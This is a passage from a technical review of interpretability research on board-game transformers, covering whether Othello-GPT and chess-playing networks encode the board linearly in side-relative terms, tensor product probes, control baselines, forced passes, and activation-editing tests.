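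Li's group was wrong to infer that the board has no linear code from the finding that colour has none, because they had tested only one description of the position. Their cautious sentence is still right if "board state" means the absolute colours. The later phrase, "nonlinear in an essential way", is much harder to defend, because changing the labels was enough to remove the nonlinearity.

If every disc on an Othello board changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. A network that predicts moves for both sides can therefore use one set of rules for "mine" and "yours", where it would need two for black and white. The choice of labels looks obvious in hindsight, but Li's group could have made this argument in 2022 and didn't, and Nanda came to it only after seeing the pattern in a neuron. Olah's prediction deserves more credit than an explanation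 devised afterwards, because he committed himself to a linear code before anyone had found one. It is still a single success on a small network with an artificial task, and Nanda called the result moderate evidence that networks represent features linearly.

Both follow-up studies used networks trained on random games, so the reversal also doesn't cover every network called "Othello-GPT". Relabelling may have less to recover in Li's championship network, because even the nonlinear colour probe was wrong on at least 9.4% of its squares.

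### Shared structure behind the 64 probes

The side-relative probe consists of 64 probes, one per square, each with three directions, for a total of 192. The method does not relate the direction for "mine on D3" to the one for "mine on D4" or "yours on D3". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) examines whether the directions have common parts.

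Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state (mine, yours or empty). It also learns a linear map M that turns the network's activations h into a small matrix B. The score for state c on square s is then

B = M(h)

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

For a given square and state, this is still a weighted sum of the activations, so the probe is no more powerful than a linear one. But all 192 of its directions must be built from 64 square vectors and three state vectors. The idea comes from tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way for neural networks to store which item fills which role. Here the squares are the roles and their states are the fillers.

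With 52 numbers per square vector and two per state vector, the probe reached 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. Any set of similar directions can be compressed somewhat, so Lee and colleagues also compressed the linear probes with a standard method that doesn't use the division into squares and states. With the same number of parameters, the compressed probes reached only 85% accuracy. They needed about one and a half times as many to reach 99%, so the division into squares and states captures structure that generic compression misses.

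The state vectors need both of their dimensions, one to separate empty squares from occupied ones and the other to separate the current player's discs from the opponent's. The square vectors partly reproduce the layout of the board, although the probe never receives it. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors are also its neighbours on the board. Li's group had already found a rough grid in 2022 when they plotted the weights of their own probes.

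Some of that layout could come from the game itself, because adjacent squares tend to have related contents. To check, Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with artificial ones. They gave each combination of square and state a random vector and added up the vectors for each board position. They then measured how well the distance between two squares, in rows and columns, predicts the similarity of their vectors. Distance explained 54% of the variance for Othello-GPT, 24% for the artificial activations, and 3% when they also coloured the squares at random. So the statistics of the game explain part of the layout, and the network adds to it.

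Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself stores the board as squares bound to states. With 64 numbers per square vector, the method can reproduce any set of linear probes exactly, so only the compressed version is informative. They also acknowledge that a researcher has to know what structure to look for. Their probe uses the side-relative labels from the earlier work, so it refines that target but does not provide a way to discover it.

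### From positions to rules

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) examines how well the original network handles the rules that lead from one position to the next, which a linear code for each position does not show. The paper first confirms the linear board code. Linear probes label squares mine, theirs or empty with about 99.4% accuracy after the sixth layer and about the same after the seventh and eighth.

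They replayed each game to determine whose turn it was, so they could include games in which a player had to pass. After a pass, "the player to move" and "the player who moves on odd turns" are different targets. An average over all positions cannot show which one the network follows.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the encoding changes as the rules require. They paired each of 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc with another legal move from the same position that does not flip that disc. Using a tensor product probe, they measured the disc's "mine" score minus its "theirs" score after each move. The two moves gave values about 14 points apart in the probe's raw scores. This comparison is better than looking at the disc before and after a move, because passing the turn swaps "mine" and "theirs" for every disc, whether or not the move flipped it.

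They then probed for whether the move just played was legal. They divided illegal moves into three types: moves onto an occupied square, moves that enclose no opposing disc, and moves that would have been legal only for the other player. For each test, they kept the earlier moves of a game and replaced the last one. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A four-way probe that also identified the type of illegal move was 78% accurate, where chance is 25%. Legality is therefore linearly decodable, but considerably less accurately than ownership. Moves onto occupied squares were the hardest class to identify, even though occupancy is the easiest part of the board state to decode.

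The network seldom makes illegal moves when it plays by itself. Cao and colleagues had it play 1,000 games against itself, sampling each move from its predicted probabilities, and 885 games contained no illegal move. That is compatible with the 0.01% error rate that Li's group reported, because their figure counts only the network's top prediction, whereas sampling sometimes picks an unlikely move. If each move has about a 0.2% chance of being illegal, 11.5% of games will contain at least one illegal move.

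Finally, they tried to detect violations without labels, using the distance between the activations at one move and the next. After an illegal move, this distance tends to be smaller than usual for that stage of the game. Given one illegal and one legal move, a detector based on this distance ranks the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, raised this to about 75% at best. At the threshold they chose, the detector also flagged 37% of legal moves. The result is a correlation, and Cao and colleagues leave open whether pushing the activations in such a direction would make the network play illegally.

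Other neurons also implement the enclosing rule, as neuron 1393 does. Cao and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Singh and others that fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the true state of the board. The neurons that implement the rule were concentrated in layers 5 and 6, and Nanda had found neuron 1393 in layer 5.

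## Chess and other games: how far the side-relative code extends

Players alternate in chess as they do in Othello, but a chess square can be empty or hold any of six kinds of piece in two colours. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. They read a game as a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and predict the next character. Neither was given the rules or a board, yet 99.6% of the smaller network's moves and 99.8% of the larger one's were legal.

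Karvonen then trained linear probes to sort each square into 13 classes, one for empty squares and one for each kind of piece on each side. He used 10,000 games for training and another 10,000 for testing. The best layers gave these accuracies:

| Network | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| 16 layers | 99.6% | 74.7% |

At 99.1% a probe gets about one square wrong in every two positions, and at 99.6% about one in every four.

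The smaller network reached its best accuracy at layer 6. The larger one did not reach a comparable level until layer 12, so probing it only at layer 6 would have underestimated what it computes.

### Probes that only ever see one side

Karvonen followed Nanda and colleagues in calling his target side-relative, but implemented it differently. He trained one group of 64 probes on positions with white to move and another group on positions with black to move, rather than relabelling the pieces on alternate moves. Within each group the player to move never changes, so "my pawn" always refers to a pawn of the same colour. Labelling the pieces by colour instead would change neither the probes' weights nor their scores.

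In the notation used earlier, s is fixed, and the probe finds a·v + b·w whatever the sizes of a and b. A network that stored only absolute colour or only ownership would pass this test. So the 99% figures show that the board is linearly decodable on each player's turn, but not that the code is side-relative.

Karvonen's scores for individual pieces have the same problem. The probe identified the mover's own pieces slightly better than the opponent's for all six kinds of piece in the 8-layer network, and for five of the six in the 16-layer network. If this held on both players' turns, it would suggest that the networks treat the mover's pieces differently from the opponent's. But the published scores do not separate white's turns from black's. If they come only from white's turns, the difference may just mean that white pieces are a little easier to decode.

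Karvonen's paper includes neither of the two tests from the Othello studies that could distinguish the codes. The first trains a single probe on both players' turns, once with each set of labels. The second applies the probes trained on white's turns to black's turns, with and without swapping the colours in their output.

### Where the white and black probes failed

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) state in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* that linear probes on chess networks "were unsuccessful on the (white, black) representation". They cite a paper by Karvonen that contains no such result. However, in the technical notes of an earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen (2024) reports that a linear probe for white and black pieces reached 86% accuracy. He explains that such a probe trains on activations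 from every move, but he does not say which network or layer he used. His per-side probes scored between 98.0% and 99.2%, and probes on random networks scored about 71%.

| Labels | One player's turns | Both players' turns |
|---|---|---|
| White, black, empty | 98.0–99.2% | 86% |
| Mine, yours, empty | The same probes | No figure |

The 86% is better evidence for a side-relative code than the 99%. If the network stored only absolute colour, the direction for a white knight would be the same on every turn, and pooling the turns should barely lower accuracy. The drop of at least 12 points suggests that part of the code changes with the turn.

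"Unsuccessful" is still too strong, since 86% is a little more than halfway from the random network's score to the per-side probes'. We also can't tell from this figure how much colour the probe could read. A probe that recognised every kind of piece but guessed its colour at random would score 75% with all 32 pieces on the board and 87.5% with 16. It could do better than random guessing by using location, which is a good guide to colour. For example, a rook on a1 is usually white. So 86% is compatible with colour having no direction of its own, and also with a weak absolute code alongside the side-relative one.

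The drop could also come from where the probes read. Each per-side probe always reads the same character, either the full stop before white's move or the space before black's, while a pooled probe has to work at both. If the network stores the board somewhat differently at the two characters, the pooled probe's accuracy will fall whichever labels are used. A pooled probe for "mine" and "yours" would help to separate these explanations, but the table doesn't include one.

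### Could a chess network store both codes?

A network has more reason to track absolute colour in chess than in Othello, because chess pieces never change colour. An absolute record needs updating only on the squares that a move touches, whereas a side-relative record has to relabel every piece on every turn. As in Othello, though, a side-relative record lets the network use a single set of rules for both players. A network might keep some of each, with a and b both nonzero.

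*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) offers some support for an absolute component in a chess network. The network has 12 layers and was trained on 94 million Lichess games, in a notation that gives each move's starting and destination squares, such as "e2e4". Davis and his co-authors trained linear probes for absolute colours on activations from the last five tokens of each game. These activations mix the two sides, since a game can end on either player's move.

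The weights of the probe for piece and colour together were close to the sum of the weights of two separate probes, one for kind of piece and one for colour. Edits based on the linear probes also succeeded 88% of the time by the paper's measure. Both results would be surprising if colour had left no linear trace. But edit success doesn't measure how accurately colour can be decoded, and the kind of piece on a given square is already a clue to its colour. Training probes for both absolute and side-relative colour on this network would test the question directly.

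### A mirrored board

Swapping the colours and passing the turn preserves the legal moves in Othello but not in chess, because white's pawns advance up the board and black's advance down it. Getting an equivalent chess position also requires reflecting the board from top to bottom, so that e2 becomes e7. If a chess network uses one set of rules for both players, it might therefore represent squares, as well as pieces, from the mover's side.

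Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the 8-layer chess network and found a feature that fits a side-relative code. It responded to a white knight on e2 when black was to move and to a black knight on e7 when white was to move. In both cases, the opponent has a knight one square in front of their own back rank. This is only one feature, and although the researchers interpret it as a "mirrored perspective", they call such readings subjective.

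If much of the board were stored this way, even a pooled probe for "mine" and "yours" could do badly on chess, because the direction that represented "my knight on f3" on white's turn would represent "my knight on f6" on black's. Relabeling the squares too, with ranks counted from the mover's side, would fix this. Per-side probes cannot detect the mirroring either, since it only renames the squares within one side's positions.

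### How the dictionary-learning study built in the target

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers usually have no answer key for judging them. Karvonen and Wright's group used board games as one. They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each of two networks, the 8-layer chess network and the original Othello-GPT, and compared the features with lists of board properties such as "there is a knight on f3". There are 768 such properties for chess, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and 128 for Othello.

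The first measure, coverage, takes the feature that best predicts each property, computes its F1 score (from 0 to 1), and averages over the properties. The second, board reconstruction, selects features that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a property. It then marks a property as present whenever any of its selected features is active, and scores the resulting board.

Because the features typically represented pieces relative to the player to move, the group recorded activations only at the token just before white's move. The main text names the pieces by colour and an appendix calls them "mine" and "yours", but the two descriptions are equivalent at these tokens. Had the group used colour labels on every turn, a feature for "my disc on D3" would have indicated a black disc about half the time and a white one the other half. The feature would have failed the 95% requirement,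 and the autoencoder would have scored badly despite having learned a valid feature.

This choice makes the measures fairer, but it also means the scores below cannot be evidence for a side-relative code. The group based that claim on its inspection of the features.

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
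| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For chess, the group also ignored pieces still on their starting squares, since anyone who knows how far a game has gone can guess many of them. An autoencoder on the first layer, which holds very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction when unmoved pieces counted and 0.01 when they did not. The linear probe's score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 when the group left out both unmoved pieces and empty squares. Unmoved pieces therefore don't by themselves explain Karvonen's high accuracies.

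The same study contains some new negative results. Linear probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of 15 properties, including whether there is a pin on the board (0.67), whether the mover has a fork (0.68) and whether the mover can capture the opponent's queen (0.66). Karvonen and colleagues say this suggests that the network does not represent these properties linearly, and that further experiments would be needed to tell whether it represents them at all.

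After Othello, it would be sensible to try other targets first. "Can capture the queen" combines the queen's position with the squares the mover attacks, and a network could store both linearly without storing the combination. The linear probe for squares the opponent threatens, which used a separate label for each square, reached 0.96. A probe for pins could likewise label each square by whether the piece on it is pinned. Some of the low scores may also reflect rarity, because false positives lower F1 more when a property seldom occurs.

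### Human games and the size of the dataset

Li and colleagues had much less success with the Othello network trained on human games than with the one trained on random games. This raised the question of whether networks form a good model of the board only when they train on large synthetic datasets. Karvonen suspected that the dataset of human games was too small, and his Lichess dataset was 120 times as large.

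His chess results show that synthetic games are not necessary, but they don't establish why the Othello network did poorly, because he changed the game, the notation and the number of games at once. A direct test would be to train some Othello networks on random games and others on the same number of human games.

Evidence on dataset size within a single game comes from Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained chess networks of the same design on different collections of games and had each one play black against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The table gives the share of games in which the network eventually made an illegal move, for networks with ordinary next-token training:

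| Training games | Number | Games with an illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 500,000 | 95.4% |
| Random | 2 million | 85.4% |
| Random | 10 million | 67.3% |
| High-quality | 500,000 | 82.3% |
| Lichess | 16 million | 10.7% |

Training on more games helped, as Karvonen's explanation predicts. At 500,000 games, the network trained on high-quality play also did better than the one trained on random moves, so realistic games did not hurt performance here. Part of that advantage may come from shorter games, since a network that has learned to play well can checkmate a random opponent before it has many chances to make an illegal move. The test also measures legal play, which is only indirect evidence about what a probe would find.

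### Grid worlds

Researchers have also compared targets in simulated worlds where an agent moves around a grid. The counterpart of "mine or yours" there is a description of the world from the agent's position. *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (Yun, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the grey key". One transformer received the layout after every action, while a "blindfolded" one had to work mostly from the initial layout and the list of actions. Nonlinear probes then recovered the type of object in each cell, and Yun's group scored them on the whole grid and on the 3 × 3 block around the agent.

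| Network | Whole board | Whole board, random weights | Around the agent | Around the agent, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives every layout | 56.6 | 27.4 | 84.4 | 47.7 |
| Blindfolded | 64.4 | 24.4 | 75.2 | 47.8 |

The scores are mean average precision, out of 100. Compared with random weights, the network that received every layout gained more around the agent, while the blindfolded one gained more on the whole board. A network that receives the current layout can rely less on a stored map, so the better target may depend on the input as well as the task. This was not a reversal, because no probe had failed first. The 3 × 3 block also selects cells near the agent without describing them as left or right of it.

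*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) offers a closer parallel to a failed probe, although both of its targets are map-like. Its small transformers predict the next step of a walker that must reach a fixed endpoint after 20 steps. One target combines the walker's displacement from its start, divided by the number of steps taken, with the logarithm of that step count. The other is a set of three values that determine the probabilities of the next step.

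Just after the first attention layer, linear probes explained 85% to 99% of the variation in the displacement target on held-out states, but could not yet cleanly recover the next-step values. After the following MLP, the fit to displacement dropped sharply, and by the end of the network linear probes could recover the next-step values. Probing a layer for the wrong target would have produced a negative result, though here too nobody had published one beforehand.

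Dividing by the number of steps also matters. The attention head averages the moves so far, giving the average displacement per step. The walker's position is that average multiplied by the number of steps, so, like colour in Othello, it is a product of two stored quantities. Because the number of steps is never negative, a linear probe fails much less severely here than it does for colour. For a walker that returns to its start after 20 steps, a linear fit from average displacement to position over the first eight steps would account for about 64% of the variation.

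## Whether a side-relative target does part of the network's work

Nanda and colleagues relabelled each Othello board by, in effect, multiplying the colour of every disc by a sign that depends on whose turn it is. A linear probe fails on colour because it cannot do this multiplication. A sceptic could therefore say that the new probe succeeded because the researchers did the multiplication for it. On this view, the network's code is as nonlinear as Li and colleagues claimed, and relabelling only moved the nonlinearity from the probe, where it was visible, into the labels. Anyone who distrusts a nonlinear probe because it may compute what it appears to read should be equally wary of labels that a researcher computed in advance.

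### One multiplication, in the probe or in the label

Nanda conjectured that the earlier nonlinear probe had computed the XOR of ownership and the turn, which sharpens the objection. If he was right, connecting the activations with the colours requires an XOR with the turn. Li's group left that step to the probe, and Nanda's group did it while preparing the labels.

Nanda called this speculation, and the later paper did not test it, but the paper's accuracies are consistent with it. If the side-relative figures start after the first layer, the nonlinear colour probe is 2.3 points less accurate than the linear ownership probe after that layer, and 0.7 to 1.5 points less accurate after each later one. A probe that read ownership and then multiplied it imperfectly by the turn would produce this gap. The evidence is weak, because any probe for the board should improve as the network works out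 more of the board. A better test would be to check whether the trained probe's hidden units combine ownership with the turn.

The objection also assumes that colour is basic and ownership is derived from it. Algebraically, each is the other multiplied by the turn: m = s·c and c = s·m. Someone who started from "mine" and "yours" could object that Li's labels had the turn multiplied in. Multiplying the labels helps a linear probe only if the activations already vary with the product. If Othello-GPT had stored colour along a fixed direction, the black/white probe would have worked and relabelling would have made it fail. The objection cannot explain why the black/white probe failed and relabelling made it work.

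Nanda trained his earliest linear probes separately on odd and even moves, without using the multiplication. Selecting only odd moves does give the probe information about whose turn it is, but nothing else. The labels on those positions are plain colours and the probe is linear, so neither contains a product.

### What the turn adds

Suppose a probe has correctly identified the owner of every disc. Only two coloured boards are then possible, each with the other's colours reversed. The 34 discs on an average board over a game can be coloured in 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) ways, and knowing whose turn it is only decides between two of them.

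This can be put more formally. Let C be the board in colours, M the board in terms of ownership, and S whose turn it is, and let I(h; X) be the information, in bits, that the activations h carry about X. Then

I(h; C) ≤ I(h; C, S) = I(h; M, S) ≤ I(h; M) + 1

The equality holds because anyone who knows the turn can convert C into M and back. The same steps work with C and M exchanged, so the two targets differ by at most one bit per position. The new labels therefore cannot be supplying the board. This doesn't completely answer the sceptic, because the linear probe had trouble with the multiplication rather than a lack of information.

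The extra bit is also easy to get. *othello gpt 0* (2025), a blog post about a version of Othello-GPT for a smaller board, describes the relabelling as a single line of code that reverses the sign of every second position without using the moves.

The network seems to represent whose turn it is linearly. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a new network of the same design on 5 million random games. His linear probes for which colour moves next were more than 99% accurate, and the directions for "black to play" and "white to play" were nearly opposite. Colour can therefore be computed from linear readings of ownership and turn, with one change of sign for the whole board. Suppose the turn reading is wrong in 1% of positions, miscolouring every disc in them, and the ownership reading is 99.6% accurate, like the best probe of Nanda and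 colleagues. Colour would then be correct on about 99.1% of squares, compared with 98.7% for their best nonlinear colour probe. This is only an estimate, because the turn and ownership probes were trained on different networks.

Changing the label from "black" to "mine" still leaves the network to work out who owns each disc, which is the hardest part of the problem. A disc can change hands many times, and knowing whose turn it is doesn't reveal which discs have flipped. If the network had the wrong owner for the disc on D3, multiplying the label by the turn would not correct it. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, to update the board after each move, and Othello-GPT has eight. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats the network's method of computing the board as something researchers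 do not yet understand.

### Random networks and random labels

These replies are arguments about the labels, and controls can test them. If the new target makes the task easy, the task should also be easy when the probe is trained on a network that has learned nothing. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) lists spurious correlations among the weaknesses of probing, and Othello has many of them. Baldwin found that his probe's directions for adjacent squares are similar, which suggests that the probe for one square uses the state of its neighbours.

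The most obvious control is a linear probe for ownership on a network with random weights. The published figures for Othello are inconclusive because Nanda and colleagues do not name the target for their random-network row, and its accuracies are implausibly low. A fair baseline for ownership would also differ slightly from the one for colour, because the player who has just moved usually has more discs. A probe that detected occupied squares and always predicted "yours" would therefore be right somewhat more than half the time, without any information about whose turn it was.

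Karvonen's chess results come closer to a proper control, because the side to move was already given for each of his per-side probes. These probes still did far worse on networks with random weights than on the trained networks, so information about the turn did not make up for a network that had not learned to track the board.

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address a different concern, that a probe could learn almost any labels it is given. The tasks assign each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. If a probe also does well on these labels, its selectivity is low, and its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

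To test the relabelling in the Othello probe, a researcher could draw a random sign for each of the 59 move numbers, use the same signs in every game, and multiply the colours by them. Like the real relabelling, this control would add one bit per position, shared by all squares and available from the move number. If the multiplication alone explained the probe's success, a random pattern of signs should work about as well as the alternating one. Random labels for individual squares would instead test whether the probe can memorise.

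If the network instead stores ownership, a typical random pattern will agree with the alternating one on about half the move numbers. The covariance between labels and activations then largely cancels, and accuracy should fall back to about 75%. Li, Nanda and Hazineh's groups do not report this control, but absolute colour, the pattern in which every sign is +1, is an existing case of it, and it fails.

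### Why the first layer already scores 91%

After one layer, a linear probe for ownership is about 91% accurate, or about 83% accurate on discs alone. That is suspiciously high, because the network has hardly begun to compute the flips. Some first-layer attention heads collect the current player's moves or the opponent's, which gives the network a record of who played where. Part of the probe's score could come from that record alone.

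If flips landed on discs at random, a rule that gave each disc to the player who placed it would be right on about 78% of squares by the middle of the game, including the empty ones. Every move flips at least one disc, so by then there have been nearly as many flips as there are discs, and about 59% of discs would have flipped an even number of times and would still belong to the player who placed them. This estimate is rough because many moves flip several discs, which lowers the true figure, while corner discs never flip and edge discs seldom do, which raises it.

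Even so, the first layer's 91% is well above 78%. A linear probe can beat the simple rule by using neighbouring squares, since a disc surrounded by my moves is more likely to be mine. The right baseline would be a linear probe whose only inputs are, for each square, whether I or my opponent played there. If that probe reached 91%, the first layer could score 91% without computing any flips.

The sceptic would still have to explain the later layers. The share of discs assigned the wrong owner falls from about 17% to less than 1% by the seventh layer. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* is consistent with this, reporting that early layers of an Othello network capture static attributes such as the edges of the board, while deeper layers reflect changes to the discs. The objection is therefore strongest against the first-layer score and weakest against the later layers, where the ownership code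 is most accurate.

### Forced passes

A player who has no legal move must pass, and the other player then moves twice in a row. After one pass, black moves on even turns and white on odd ones, so a label based on move parity has the wrong sign for every disc until someone passes again or the game ends.

Whether this happens depends on how the games are written down. If each pass had its own token, the parity of the sequence would always match the turn. Li and colleagues describe a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square and none for passes. Nanda and Baldwin both describe 61, with token 0 reserved for passing. But Baldwin also explains that counting the moves is not enough to find the next player, because his random games include passes. That would be true only if passes were left out of the sequence, even though his vocabulary has a token for them.

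The definitions of "mine" differ too:

| Source | Which discs are "mine" | Correct after a pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Black on odd moves, white on even moves | No |
| *othello gpt 0* | Sign changes at every second position | No |
| Hazineh and colleagues | Depends on the length of the sequence | No |
| Baldwin | Discs of the colour about to move | Yes |
| *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* | Discs of the player whose move it is | Yes |

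Leaving out games with a pass, as Nanda did, keeps the parity labels correct but removes the only positions that could show whether the network tracks the player to move or parity. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on games without passes and tests it on positions with 54 discs, just after a pass. If the network tracks the player to move, the probe should be nearly perfect on labels for the true turn. On parity labels, it should get every disc wrong and only the ten empty squares right, an accuracy of about 16%. If the network tracks parity, the two scores should be reversed.

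Nobody seems to have published this test. Baldwin comes closest, since he labels the board by the true turn and trains a probe for the turn itself, but he does not score positions after a pass separately. His overall score of more than 99% is not enough to answer the question because passes are rare. If one game in twenty had a pass with ten moves left, fewer than 1% of positions would come after one, and a network that only counted moves could still score above 99%. The turn probe is probably detecting parity in the first layer, where the network can hardly have computed that a player had no legal move.

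The network's legal play is indirect evidence that it tracks whose turn it really is. After a pass, a network that tracked the wrong player would often choose an illegal move, though less often near the end of the game, when most empty squares may be legal for both sides. Li's network chose an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. If the test games included passes, the network must have corrected for most of them somewhere. But it could have done so late, after building the board from parity, so a probe at the middle layers would still be worth training.

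Passes also weaken one of the replies to the sceptic, that working out whose turn it is takes almost no computation. In ordinary positions, counting the moves is enough. After a pass, it also requires knowing that a player had no legal move, which depends on the board. If a researcher uses the true turn, the label then contains one bit that is hard to compute, though still only one.

### Squared distance and the search for a neutral target

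There is probably no neutral description of the world that would let researchers call a representation linear or nonlinear without first choosing labels. In the gravity example that Martin Wattenberg contributed to the paper with Nanda, a neuron that holds the squared distance is nonlinear for one target and linear for another. The paper suggests that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

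The example can be taken a step further. Newton's law divides by the squared distance, so a network might find it easier to work with logarithms:

log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log d

Here, taking logarithms turns the formula for the force F into a weighted sum. A network that used this formula might store log d, where d is the distance between two objects. A linear probe for log d would then succeed, although neither distance nor squared distance would be represented linearly. All three targets describe the same separation.

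So the sceptic can't treat "black" and "white" as neutral labels, because they are as much a choice as "mine" and "yours" and are only more familiar to a spectator. One description may still fit the network's computation better than the other, depending on what its later layers use, but testing that requires interventions.

### Targets that would be cheating

Even if every target is a choice, researchers are not free to pick any target that makes the probe succeed. Suppose an Othello network kept a linear record of who placed each disc but never computed a flip. A researcher could define a new target by taking each disc's current owner and switching it if the disc had flipped an odd number of times. This target is the player who placed the disc, so a linear probe would read it almost perfectly.

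The researcher might then claim that the network represented the board linearly, in terms of a closely related variable. But recovering the actual board from that variable would require knowing how often each disc had flipped. That information takes up to one bit per disc, or about 34 bits in an average position, and working it out means replaying the game. The target would therefore contain the computation that the researcher credited to the network.

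Another way to cheat is to take the labels from the activations. If each position is labeled by whether its activation vector lies on the positive side of any chosen direction, a linear probe will succeed on any network, trained or not. Nanda got the idea for his target from a neuron's activations, but he computed the labels from the game record alone, so the probe could have failed.

| Target | Needed to recover the colours | Where it comes from |
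|---|---|---|
| Mine, yours, empty | Whose turn it is: one bit per position | The move count, unless someone has passed |
| Who placed each disc | Odd or even number of flips: up to one bit per disc | Replaying the game |
| Side of a random direction | Nearly the whole board | Computing it from the moves |

The comparison suggests that changing the target is legitimate if translating between the old and new labels takes much less computation than deriving either from the network's input, and if the translation does not use the activations. Probes for the new target should also fail on a network with random weights and on a baseline that has only the raw moves, since neither has learned the state. In games without passes, "mine or yours" clearly meets the translation requirement. The evidence that it meets the control requirement is good but partly indirect, since it relies on Li's colour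 probes and on chess.

Passing this test does not prove that the network is organised around the new variable. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that with enough random features, a linear probe can read almost any sufficiently smooth target. In one simulation, they passed two numbers through a fixed random transformation and then a small neural network. With about 100 hidden units, linear probes could recover both numbers almost perfectly even when the network was untrained. This does not always happen, since linear colour probes on the 512 activations of Li's random Othello network did little more than recognise occupied squares.

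Kutluozen and colleagues suggest reversing the probe to predict the activations from the variables. They measure "reverse predictivity", the share of the activations' variance that the variables explain. Among networks with 1,024 hidden units, it was 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for one trained without the penalty, and about 0.2 for the random one, although ordinary linear probes were essentially perfect on all three.

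On Othello, the reversed test could directly compare how much of the activations' variance each target explains. In the simple model h = μ + m·w + s·u, ownership would explain |w|²/(|w|² + |u|²) of the variance, and colour would explain none. The test would also expose many targets copied from the activations. For example, if all 512 directions varied equally, the label for one random direction would explain only about 0.1% of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues treat a low score as evidence against a dominant linear code for the chosen variables, but they don't treat a high score as proof of one. They tested simulations and image models, and found that the image models fell between random features and a fully linear code.

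### Do networks represent every XOR anyway?

If a network linearly represents two features, a linear probe can also read their AND and their OR by applying a threshold to their sum, but XOR needs more than such a threshold. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Sam Marks describes Rohin Shah's claim that language models linearly represent the XOR of two features even when they have no obvious use for it. Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments to disprove it, but the results supported Shah's claim.

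The result is puzzling because there are so many XORs. N features have roughly 2ᴺ of them, counting those that combine more than two features. For the ownership of 64 squares together with the turn, that would be about 37 quintillion, in a residual stream with 512 dimensions. The post considers the possibility that networks compute XORs by accident, so that they do not use up extra capacity. One commenter explained how this could happen. For features a and b with values 0 and 1,

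a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

If the network computes the product ab for any reason and stores it in a separate direction, a weighted sum of a, b and ab gives the XOR. Any other function of the two features would also work, provided it isn't a weighted sum of them. The same commenter did not expect this to hold in every network, since storing two features this way takes three dimensions and a network might use only two.

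Another participant suggested looking at a small algorithmic task in which learning the XORs would not help the network. Othello-GPT comes close to that experiment. It linearly represents who owns each disc and, judging by Baldwin's network, whose turn it is. Colour is the XOR of the two. The linear colour probes of Nanda and colleagues got only about 53% of discs right, so the strongest form of the claim, that networks always represent such XORs linearly, is false for this network, although a faint trace of colour may be present.

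The symmetry of Othello suggests why. Legal moves depend only on ownership, so combining ownership with the turn to get colour would do little to help predict them, and the network's later neurons might not produce that combination even by accident. Nanda estimates that the board already takes up about 128 of the 512 dimensions, and separate directions for colour would take up to 64 more. Such combinations may be more useful in language models. When a statement is followed by "Yes" or "No", whether the answer is correct is an XOR of the statement's truth and the answer word. One reply to the post notes that some researchers treat this kind of correctness as a basic feature, so in language too, which variable counts as basic depends on the description.

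The debate matters for any attempt to fix a failed probe by multiplying its labels by a context variable. If a network represented most XORs, probes for almost any such target would succeed, and their success would not show which variable the network primarily represents. The Othello result is informative because probes for colour failed on the same activations where probes for ownership succeeded.

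## Whether the network uses the re-chosen variable

A linear probe can read who owns each disc from Othello-GPT's activations, but the network might not use that information to choose its moves. To find out, researchers change the activations so that the probe reads a different board, then check whether the network's moves fit the new board.

### Editing one square

Li and colleagues designed the test that later groups adopted. Each test case has a partial game, one square and a new state for that square, such as black instead of white. The test has five steps:

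1. Run the network on the partial game up to a chosen layer.
2. Edit the activation vector at the latest move until the probe reports the new state. The list of moves that the network receives stays the same.
3. Let the network compute the next layer, edit again, and continue in this way to the last layer.
4. Work out which moves are legal on the altered board. If there are N of them, take the network's N most probable moves.
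5. Count the predicted moves that are illegal on the altered board, add the legal moves that the prediction missed, and average this count over all cases.

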